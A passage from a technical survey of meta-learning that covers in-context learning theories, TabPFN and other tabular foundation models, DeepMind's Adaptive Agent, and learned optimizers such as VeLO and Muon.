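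If ordinary network layers come before the attention layer, the gradient step acts on embeddings instead of raw inputs. This is close to ANIL, the version of MAML that adapts only the final layer. On sine waves, such a transformer made nearly the same predictions as a meta-learned network whose final layer took one gradient step.

Later theory strengthened the result for simple cases. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, in the setting it studies, a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) argues that transformers with standard attention may learn to classify by a related method, gradient descent with a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs).

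The evidence is much weaker for real language models. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) described in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning, and reported that the two behaved similarly on real tasks. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) disagreed. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, but when Shen and colleagues reordered the eight examples in a prompt, the predictions of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, changed. They also pointed out that the hand-built layer divides by $N$, the number of examples, so weights that suit two examples would not suit ten.

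Another of their objections is less convincing. The hand-built matrices consist almost entirely of zeros and LLaMA's do not, but von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected gradient descent to explain only part of in-context learning. (Some newer language models do take explicit gradient steps on their own weights as they read.)

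### Why ordinary data could teach it

Garg, von Oswald and their colleagues designed their training data to teach in-context learning, which leaves open how ordinary text could teach the same skill. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated this question in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using the Omniglot dataset of handwritten characters.

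Chan and colleagues showed a transformer eight labelled characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, unlike in few-shot episodes, so the transformer could either memorise the label or look it up among the eight examples. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character appeared three times among those eight. To test which strategy the transformer had learned, the researchers gave it four examples each of two unfamiliar characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1.

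In-context learning appeared only when the training data combined burstiness with many rare characters. It grew stronger as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, and when one character could have several labels. These conditions make memorising harder and make earlier examples in the context more useful. Natural text has similar properties. An unusual surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear twenty times in one. A word such as "bank" can change its meaning between documents but usually keeps the same meaning within one. A corpus can therefore contain many passages that work rather like episodes, even though nobody divided it into episodes.

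In most of these experiments, transformers that learned well from context were bad at remembering the training labels. The transformers had both abilities when a character's frequency was proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, where $r$ is its rank from most to least common and $\alpha$ was about 1. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same law.

In-context learning could also fade with longer training. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, reproduced both its appearance and its disappearance in a simplified model that chooses between a predictor based on memory and one based on context. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that pretraining data with many rare items helped models select the right task when conditions changed, but made them generalise worse,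 especially when data was scarce.

The role of the architecture is less clear. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance in the Omniglot experiment. But *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) reports that LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned in context after training on a small artificial language.

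### The case for recognition

That 2021 work also gave the opposing view its theory. Suppose that each document in the pretraining data reflects a hidden concept $c$, such as a topic or a type of task. A model that reads a prompt can then predict the answer $y$ by weighing the concepts that might have produced it:

$$P(y\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_c P(y\mid c,\text{prompt})\,P(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

More examples make the right concept more probable, so accuracy improves even though the model had already learned how to do the task. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a few examples can be enough under similar assumptions, and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

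In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, with random labels in place of the correct ones. A model that learned the task from the examples should have failed. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points in almost every case, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Other changes often did more harm. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points for several models. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. The examples evidently helped by showing what kind of text and answer to expect.

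One of the models, MetaICL, applied episodic training to language. Its developers further trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, on many labelled datasets, each presented as examples in a prompt. Random labels lowered its scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than for the other models. Min and colleagues concluded that the extra training had taught it to ignore the link between inputs and labels. A likely reason is that labels such as "positive" kept their usual meaning, so the model could do well without using that link. N-way K-shot tasks prevent this by renumbering the classes in every episode.

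Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt bring out training data the model has memorised. When the examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with this memorisation.

### The case for learning

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognition from learning by changing the labels in two ways. With random labels, as in Min and colleagues' experiment, a model can only recognise the task. To test learning, Pan and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced each class label with a number, reassigned at random for each prompt as in an N-way K-shot task.

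They ran both tests on 16 datasets with three families of models. With random labels, even a model with 350 million weights did about 10 points better than guessing, but larger models and more examples hardly improved on this. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did badly, while large ones kept improving with more examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a model with 66 billion weights did as well as they did with the real labels. Most of the models Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer, so they may have missed an ability that appears mainly in larger ones.

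According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), small models tend to stick to the usual meaning of labels even when the examples contradict it, while sufficiently large ones can learn labels unrelated to the task. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 got better at learning regression tasks as it worked through a series of them in one prompt, apparently by adapting its priors to the kind of task.

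Pan and colleagues conceded that their test does not fully settle the matter, because a model might map the arbitrary numbers back to concepts it already has, which would be a more advanced form of recognition. Their results were also weaker on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### Where the dispute stands

Recent work mostly treats recognition and learning as two abilities of the same model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced them to different attention heads. One set of heads moves the model's internal state towards the possible answers for the task, and another moves it towards the correct answer among them.

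*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains when a model should memorise its training tasks and when it should use a general method. In its experiments on small artificial problems, a trade-off between accuracy and complexity predicted models' shifts between the two strategies. The trade-off favours the general method more as the number of training tasks grows. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, some in-context learning appeared with 1,000 different training functions, and 10,000 were enough for nearly full performance.

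In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of open language models trained on real text, with copies saved at many stages of training. In one test, the prompt contained a sequence of random tokens and later repeated its beginning, and the model had to supply the next token. The models succeeded on sequences they had almost certainly never seen, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. But their accuracy fell when the sequences contained rarer tokens. A program for copying would work equally well with any token, so Niu and colleagues also rejected the idea that the models had learned one.

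Researchers still dispute what a model can do with a truly new task. In the Bayesian account, a task with zero probability after pretraining keeps zero probability whatever the prompt contains. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) accepts this but points out that a model can still do such a task by combining parts it knows. If so, "recognition" includes much of what people would call learning.

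Tests from early 2026 found clear limits to in-context learning. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models could represent new meanings defined in a prompt but often failed to use them, and that the best reasoning models of the time were also unreliable. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from a supplied text, and the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence about the leading models at the end of 2026.

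### Training an in-context learner on episodes

When a model has trained on much of the web, it is hard to be sure that any test task is new to it. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, got around this problem by returning to episodes. (Other researchers train transformers in a similar way on synthetic tables.)

GEOM, a model by Braccaioli and colleagues, takes 25 labelled images and one query image and predicts the query's class in a single pass. They trained it on 5-way 5-shot episodes from Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets in ten domains, including plants, vehicles, microscopy and satellite images. For each test, they left one domain out of training. Unlike a typical language model, GEOM gives the same answer whatever the order of the examples.

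GEOM matched and sometimes beat similar models trained on one large dataset, though not in every case. When trained on the datasets one after another, it kept improving without forgetting the earlier ones. The test domains were less new than the design suggests, because GEOM's image embeddings came from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many animals and vehicles. As in Hu and colleagues' three-step method, pretraining provided the features, and the model learned from the episodes how to use a support set.

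## Models still trained across many tasks on purpose

Since 2020, explicit meta-learning has had its clearest success on tables of data. A typical problem is to predict one column of a spreadsheet, such as whether a patient has a disease, from the other columns. For about twenty years, the strongest methods were ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which have to be trained from scratch on each table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented TabPFN, a transformer trained on about 130 million artificial tables. It can fill in the missing labels of a real table without changing its weights.

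TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, which means it is trained on artificial tables that a program draws at random from a chosen prior. Each table is one task, with the labelled rows as the support set and the rows with hidden labels as the query set.

### How TabPFN learns from artificial tables

The program makes each table in five steps:

1. Draw general properties, such as the number of rows and columns.
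2. Draw a random causal graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows without loops. Give each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories.
3. For each row, feed random noise into the nodes that have no incoming arrows, and pass the results along the arrows, adding a little noise each time.
4. Pick some nodes at random as the columns and one as the label. The other nodes stay hidden.
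5. Add the flaws of real data, for example by deleting values or distorting columns.

Some graphs fall into separate pieces, which produces columns that have nothing to do with the label.

The transformer receives up to 2,048 labelled rows and predicts the labels of 128 others. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x$ is a row with a hidden label, $y$ is that label, and $q_\theta$ is the probability the network gives it. The average runs over all the tables the program can produce. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

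To use TabPFN on a real table, the user supplies the labelled and unlabelled rows together. The network gives every cell its own embedding, and its layers alternate between attention across each row and attention down each column. In a table of patients, for example, row attention relates a patient's age to the same patient's blood pressure, while column attention relates that age to other patients' ages. Unlabelled rows attend only to labelled ones, so they cannot influence one another. One forward pass is enough for a prediction, but by default TabPFN averages four passes over differently prepared copies of the table, or eight when the label is a number.

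### Why the result is close to Bayesian prediction

Suppose the program could make only two kinds of table, equally often. In one kind the label copies column A, in the other it copies column B, and in both a random 10% of labels are wrong. A new table has one labelled row in which A and B differ, and its label matches A. By Bayes' rule, the table is of the first kind with probability 0.9. For a new row with A = 0 and B = 1, the probability of the label 0 is therefore

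$$0.9\cdot 0.9+0.1\cdot 0.1=0.82$$

Nobody teaches the network Bayes' rule. But among all the artificial tables that begin like this one, 82% have the label 0 in the new row, and the prediction with the lowest average loss is exactly 0.82. In general, the expected loss for a given $x$ and $D$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta),\qquad p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,g)\,p(g\mid D)\,dg$$

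Here $g$ is a process that could have generated the table. The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the network, so lowering the loss means lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q_\theta$ is from $p$ and is zero only when they are equal. This moves the network towards the Bayesian prediction $p$, which weights every possible process by how well it fits the labelled rows.

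The Bayesian account of in-context learning in language models has the same form, but a language model's prior is whatever the web contains, while TabPFN's designers chose its prior. The argument covers only tables that the program could have produced, and a network of limited size only approximates $p$. Benchmarks are needed to show whether real tables are similar enough to the generated ones.

### Results, limits and rivals

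Hollmann and colleagues used 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. They split each dataset at random ten times into 90% training and 10% test rows, and gave the rival methods up to four hours of tuning. They then rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 in classification, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest rival. With tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. The lead in regression was smaller, at 0.923 to 0.872 with default settings. This scale can make small differences look large, since the worst method gets 0 even if all of them nearly tie.

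TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and outperformed methods that had been tuned for four hours. But with 10,000 labelled rows, it took 0.2 seconds to classify a single new row, about a thousand times as long as a trained CatBoost model. Hollmann and colleagues recommended tree ensembles for larger tables.

Later versions raised the size limits:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
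|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (the version above) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Researchers have used the model widely in medicine. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists applications such as predicting blood levels of the antibiotic vancomycin and the risk that a mouth lesion will return after surgery.

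*TabFM*, by Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), describes Google's rival model, which has 400 million weights and was also trained only on artificial tables from random causal graphs. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, TabFM beat two similar models, TabPFN-3 and EXAONE-Tabular, as well as AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many conventional models. Prior Labs (2026), the company that develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* that its model of that name then overtook TabFM by 84 Elo points. A lead of that size means winning about 62% of direct comparisons.

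Most such benchmarks split rows at random, which suits these models. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained tabular models and eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. In some of these, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows, or from a group, such as a hospital, that is absent from the training rows. The pretrained models were clearly best on half the datasets, at least one of them tied for best on another 20%, and conventional methods were clearly better on the remaining 42. Once the researchers accounted for overlapping causes, only two properties predicted weaker results for the pretrained models: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from unseen groups. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, so they had no obvious interest in publicising these weaknesses.

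Prior Labs responded partly by changing the generator to produce more tables with unseen groups, many columns, and categorical columns with many values. TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned neural networks stayed ahead on large tables, unseen groups and later periods, but the gap on unseen groups and later periods disappeared for tables with at most 100,000 rows. Some of the improvement must have come from a larger network and better encoding of cells. On some grouped datasets, Prior Labs also gave its model the group labels, which the original benchmark had removed.

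### Why language models did not take over tables

A language model can also read a table in its prompt. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with eight standard methods, such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The model received labelled and unlabelled rows as text and had no tools.

Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked for memorised datasets by removing every row of one class from the labelled examples and asking for the labels of those rows. A method that learns only from the examples cannot predict the missing class, so it must score zero. Claude predicted the removed rows' labels almost perfectly on two textbook datasets, one about irises and one about breast cancer. The researchers excluded such datasets wherever memorisation could be mistaken for learning.

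They then varied the number of columns using random projections, which mix a table's columns into a chosen number of new ones. The standard methods did as well or better as columns were added, while Claude did worse. With about 16 columns or more, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. It could still copy the answer from one column among 60, so it could read the table. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference, and the cause remains unknown.

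These results come almost entirely from one model, and stronger ones have since appeared. A language model with tools could also avoid the problem by running a tree ensemble or TabPFN. But earlier claims that language models outperformed other methods on tables have also held up poorly. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews Tabula-8B, a language model trained further on tables, which reportedly beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points. Later work found test data in Tabula-8B's training set, and also found that the same base model reached 92.2% of its average classification accuracy after ordinary instruction training without tables.

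General models have proved useful as a supplement to models like TabFM. In a version called TabFM-Auto, Google's language model Gemini 3.8 Flash writes code that prepares the columns of each dataset, and TabFM makes the predictions with its weights unchanged. Kong and colleagues report that this raised TabFM's classification rating from 1,769 to 1,941 Elo points.

### Learning by trial and error

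In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. Meta-reinforcement learning trains it on many tasks so that it needs only a few attempts, or trials, at a new one. RL², introduced in 2016, does this with a recurrent network. The network's internal state, which is its memory, carries over from one trial to the next but resets when the task changes. During training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the trials of a task. At test time, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. An agent that explores in the first trial can get more reward in later ones, so training favours useful exploration without anyone programming it in.

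Hoppmann and Scholz trace the path from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. RL² learned nearly optimal strategies for simple problems, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, but performed poorly on simulated robots. A successor, VariBAD, added an explicit estimate of which task the agent was facing, and TrMRL replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the Adaptive Agent as a transformer version of VariBAD, though DeepMind's paper describes it as following RL²'s simpler approach.

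That paper, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, combined RL²'s approach with a task generator called XLand 2.0, which can produce more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Each task has a three-dimensional world, a goal, and rules about what happens when objects meet. For instance, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they touch. The generator can hide some of the rules, which the agent then has to discover by experiment. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent gets one to six trials per task during training.

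Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the team compared two automatic curricula. One kept a task only if the agent's results differed enough from those of a player that did nothing and the task met other similar conditions. The other kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of its best possible result, trained on those, and replaced them as it improved. Both worked much better than random selection, and the archive worked better than the first method, particularly when the agent had many trials.

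Memory mattered just as much. A plain recurrent network did not adapt in these worlds, but one with attention over its past states achieved most of the transformer's performance. Large transformers were also hard to train from scratch. In one comparison, a transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million until the team had it imitate a small trained agent early in training.

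More trials improved the final agent's results on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the generator. The largest gain came between the first and second trials, and scores were still rising at 13 trials, more than twice the training maximum. On 30 hand-designed tasks, the agent improved about as quickly as human players. The humans complained of lag, so their rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than their scores. In one task, the agent tried different pairs of objects until it found the right pair, then repeated the solution faster.

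The Adaptive Agent failed on a task that humans solved by using one object to move another, a situation that almost never arises in XLand. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks generally did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. But *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which offers a much simpler grid world for such research, reports that one training run of the Adaptive Agent takes five weeks, too long for most university laboratories.

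### Cheap tasks and gaps in web data

In both cases a program generates the training tasks. This removes a problem Levine pointed out in 2018, that a meta-learner with too few tasks overfits to them. The miniImageNet benchmark made its training tasks by recombining 64 classes, while each of TabPFN's 130 million tables has its own causal structure. Designers can also respond to a weakness by generating more tasks of the relevant kind, as Prior Labs did with unseen groups.

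Web text and images also cover both problems poorly. Few web pages record an agent's observations, actions and rewards over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. The web does contain many tables, but a number that means blood pressure in one table may mean temperature in the next, so knowing one table's labels is little help with another's. Few-shot benchmarks created a similar situation artificially by renumbering the classes in every episode.

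The evidence for this explanation is stronger for tables, where researchers have compared the two approaches directly. DeepMind did not test a general pretrained model on XLand tasks, so the Adaptive Agent shows that meta-learning can work there, but not that pretraining would have failed.

Poor coverage by general data is a better explanation for all of these cases than the ease of generating training data, which does not seem to be essential. MAML beat joint pretraining at predicting neural responses to stimulation, using real recordings that are expensive to collect. Some tabular models also train on real tables, though the best of these in Google's regression comparison, TabDPT-Turbo, scored about 400 Elo points below TabFM.

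GEOM, an image classifier by Braccaioli and colleagues, is a possible counterexample because it learned from episodes of real photographs, which are plentiful on the web. One version used no labels and built its tasks by altering and mixing images. But every version relied on features from ImageNet pretraining, so GEOM is little evidence that episodes could replace pretraining on images.

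## Learned optimizers

Learned optimizers apply meta-learning to the training process itself. Each task is a complete training run for some neural network, and the outer loop trains the rule that changes that network's weights. MAML, by contrast, learns where training starts and keeps ordinary gradient descent as the rule. (Alignment researchers also worry about optimizers that arise unintentionally inside a trained model, which is a separate matter.)

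### From gradients to updates

Adam, for years the standard optimizer in deep learning, refines plain gradient descent by keeping two running averages for each weight: one of its gradients, $m_t$, known as momentum, and one of its squared gradients, $v_t$. Leaving out small corrections, the update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

If one weight's gradient is always 0.01 and another's is always 1, both weights move by the step size $\alpha$ at each step. The user has to choose $\alpha$, and usually a schedule that raises it early in training and lowers it towards the end.

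A learned optimizer replaces this formula with a small neural network $u_\theta$:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-u_\theta(g_t,\,m_t,\,v_t,\,w_t,\dots)$$

For each weight, the network typically receives the current gradient $g_t$, the weight's value, and several running averages over different periods. Some versions also receive the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. A common design outputs two numbers, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $s$, and changes the weight by $0.001\,d\,e^{0.001s}$.

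A learned optimizer applies the same network to each weight separately, so one trained on a model with a few thousand weights can also run on a model with a billion. But the network has to run for every weight at every step, so an optimizer that needs fewer steps can still be slower overall if each step takes longer. This is why the network often has fewer than ten units per layer.

The outer loop works as follows:

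1. Draw a task, which consists of a dataset, a network design and random initial weights $w_0$.
2. Train that network for $T$ steps with the current rule $u_\theta$.
3. Compute the average loss over the run, $L(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell(w_t)$, or only the loss at the end.
4. Change $\theta$ slightly to lower $L$, discard the trained network, and draw another task.

After this, $\theta$ stays fixed, and anyone can use the rule in place of Adam.

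### The first neural version

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with two layers of 20 units as the update rule. One LSTM updated every weight of the model being trained but kept a separate memory for each, so the rule could use that weight's past gradients, much as momentum does.

Most of the inner runs lasted 100 steps. To train the LSTM, the researchers unrolled 20 steps at a time, backpropagating through 20 successive updates as one computation. They added up the losses from every step because the final loss alone gives little guidance about earlier updates. They also ignored the optimizer's effect on later gradients, which avoids second derivatives, as first-order MAML does.

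The LSTM optimizer beat Adam and three other standard optimizers, each with a tuned step size, on random quadratic functions and on a network with 20 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. It stayed ahead when the run was extended to 200 steps, when the network had 40 hidden units, and when the network had two hidden layers. But during its own training, the LSTM had only optimized networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs. It failed on networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Adam works with both types of unit, and switching between them is a minor decision for an engineer.

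### Why long training runs give bad outer gradients

Practical training runs last thousands or millions of steps, and backpropagating through that many updates causes two problems. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed both in the simplest learned optimizer, gradient descent with a learned step size (*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, 2018).

Take a model with one weight, the loss $\ell(w)=\frac{1}{2}w^2$, and the starting point $w_0=1$. Each step multiplies the weight by $1-\alpha$, so after $T$ steps

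$$\ell(w_T)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^{2T},\qquad \frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\alpha}=-T(1-\alpha)^{2T-1}$$

With a step size of 2.1, each step overshoots and multiplies the weight by −1.1. The outer gradient is about 61 after 10 steps and 17 billion after 100. With a step size of 0.5, the outer gradient shrinks to almost nothing. A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the product over all the steps can explode if even one direction is too steep for the current step size.

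The direction of the outer gradient can be useless too. Metz and colleagues considered the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has a shallow valley at 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. Starting from −1.2 with little momentum, the weight settles in the shallow valley. With more momentum it reaches the deeper one, and with still more it swings back and forth before settling in one of the two. The final loss therefore changes almost abruptly at certain momentum values, and these cliffs become sharper as the run gets longer. The same happened in a small neural network trained with Adam. With all randomness fixed, runs with step sizes between 0.1469 and 0.1484 began alike but had separated widely after 40 steps.

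The usual remedy is truncation, or cutting the run into short segments and backpropagating through each separately. This biases the outer gradient because it omits each update's effect on later segments. Metz and colleagues learned Adam's step size for runs of 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the step size and made the results worse. The sum of the truncated gradients tended to point away from the true gradient. A likely reason is that smaller steps reduce the loss quickly by damping noise, while the benefit of larger steps appears only later. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, a 2020 follow-up, notes that truncation does far more damage in meta-learning than in language modelling.

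The 2018 paper's solution was to smooth the cliffs by averaging the outer loss over small random changes to $\theta$. The gradient of this smoothed loss can be estimated without backpropagating through the run, by a method called evolution strategies:

$$\hat g=\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\big(L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta-\epsilon)\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The method changes the optimizer's parameters $\theta$ by a random $\epsilon$ and by $-\epsilon$, runs the training both ways, and moves $\theta$ towards the version that did better. These estimates are noisy, so Metz and colleagues combined them with ordinary backpropagated gradients and gave more weight to whichever varied less. The backpropagated gradients had about $10^5$ times less variance than the other estimates early in outer training, but about $10^{20}$ times more later.

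They used this method to train an optimizer on runs of 10,000 steps. On the kind of small image network it was trained on, the optimizer was faster than tuned Adam in both steps and wall-clock time. They believed no earlier learned optimizer had achieved this.

Later work mostly used persistent evolution strategies (PES), which update the optimizer every few dozen steps but keep a running total of the random changes, so that a late loss still counts for or against the early ones. This removes the truncation bias but not the variance. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) trained an optimizer for runs of 5,000 steps in segments of 10. Truncated evolution strategies failed because of bias and PES performed poorly because of variance, while the paper's method, designed to reduce the variance, did much better.

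### VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months

Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) then argued in *VeLO* that learned optimizers had not yet received the increases in data and computing power that had improved other areas of deep learning. They trained VeLO on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. By a later estimate, this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

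VeLO has two levels. A tiny network with two layers of four units computes the update for each weight in the model. An LSTM with 512 units generates the weights of these tiny networks, with one copy of the LSTM for each weight matrix or other block of weights. Each copy receives summary statistics for its block, the training loss, and the fraction of the run completed, so it can adjust the updates to the layer and the stage of training without adding much computation per weight.

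VeLO's developers wrote a program to generate training runs because no ready-made collection existed. The program combined image and text datasets with many kinds of network, including other learned optimizers, and varied their size, depth and other settings. The developers trained VeLO to minimize the training loss at the end of each run, using evolution strategies to estimate the outer gradients from complete runs. Users specify the number of steps in advance and tune nothing else.

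VeLO's main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 small tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. Metz and colleagues measured VeLO's speed by how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs of NAdamW, a flexible relative of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks.

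They also reported where VeLO failed:

- Above roughly 500 million weights, it fell behind. On a language model with 8 billion weights it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer that processed a quarter as much data per step.
- Its advantage shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its training, and on one task it then became worse in absolute terms.
- When it took over a partly trained model from another optimizer, the loss jumped at once, which is a serious weakness for fine-tuning.
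- In a reinforcement learning task with a simulated four-legged robot, it did worse than Adam, and in one version the robot only learned to stand still.

All of these cases lay outside VeLO's training distribution, which contained few models even a twentieth as large as 500 million weights.

### An independent evaluation

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO on four workloads from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium: predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet photographs, and predicting properties of molecules. For each workload, they set one performance target on the training data and another on the validation data, then measured how long each optimizer took to reach them. They compared VeLO with five standard optimizers left at their default settings.

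Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO did need tuning. Its one input, the planned number of steps, affects how quickly it converges. When they entered the number of steps that fit within the time limit, VeLO reached the training target on the molecule task but not on the advert task. When they entered 75% of that number, it reached the target on the advert task but not on the molecule task. This objection partly applies to Adam, since a step-size schedule also needs a planned length. Rezk and colleagues set that length to 75% of the benchmark's suggested step count.

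VeLO was not reliably better either. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss only on molecules and the lowest validation loss only on ImageNet. Adam reached all four training targets first, and VeLO reached only one of them when given the full step count.

VeLO did better on validation than the paper's title suggests. It reached three of the four validation targets sooner than any of the standard optimizers. With the full time budget, its ImageNet accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 71.4% for NAdamW and 69.9% for Adam. Rezk and colleagues suspected that VeLO's advantage was partly accidental. On several workloads, the standard optimizers overfitted the training data, and VeLO avoided this because it optimized less thoroughly and completed fewer steps in the same time. Tuned regularisation might have given the standard optimizers the same benefit.

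Four workloads are a small sample, but enough to refute the claim that VeLO is generally faster and needs no tuning. The claim mattered because the enormous amount of compute used to train VeLO is justified only if it saves enough time on new tasks. VeLOdrome's tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on, so VeLO's speed-ups there were weak evidence of how it would perform on different tasks.

### Pretraining moved the target

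Pretraining itself needs an optimizer, so it could not replace learned optimizers as it had replaced episodic training on images. Large models made better optimizers more valuable, because cutting the cost of a very expensive training run by even a few percent saves a lot of money.

Large pretrained models also made it harder to learn an optimizer. The outer loop needs thousands of inner runs, and nobody can afford thousands of pretraining runs on models with billions of weights. A learned optimizer therefore has to train on small models and generalise to models thousands or millions of times larger, which VeLO failed to do. A hand-designed rule like Adam has only a few adjustable numbers, which engineers can tune directly on moderately sized models.

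Meanwhile, people found a better rule by hand. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It computes the momentum $M$ of the whole matrix and then makes it approximately orthogonal:

$$M=U\Sigma V^\top\;\longrightarrow\;UV^\top$$

The singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the update acts in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces them with values near 1, so rare directions get as large a step as common ones.

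For example, suppose that the gradient stays constant at

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5.05&4.95\\4.95&5.05\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has singular values 10 and 0.1. The large one corresponds to a direction in which both inputs to the layer rise together, and the small one to a direction in which one rises as the other falls. Adam rescales each entry separately and produces a matrix of four equal numbers, which acts only in the first direction. Muon produces a multiple of the identity matrix, which acts equally in both.

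Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short series of matrix multiplications. With the commonly used constants, each round changes a singular value $s$ to

$$3.4445\,s-4.7750\,s^3+2.0315\,s^5$$

Dividing the example matrix by its size gives two singular values of about 1 and 0.01. Five rounds bring both to about 0.70.

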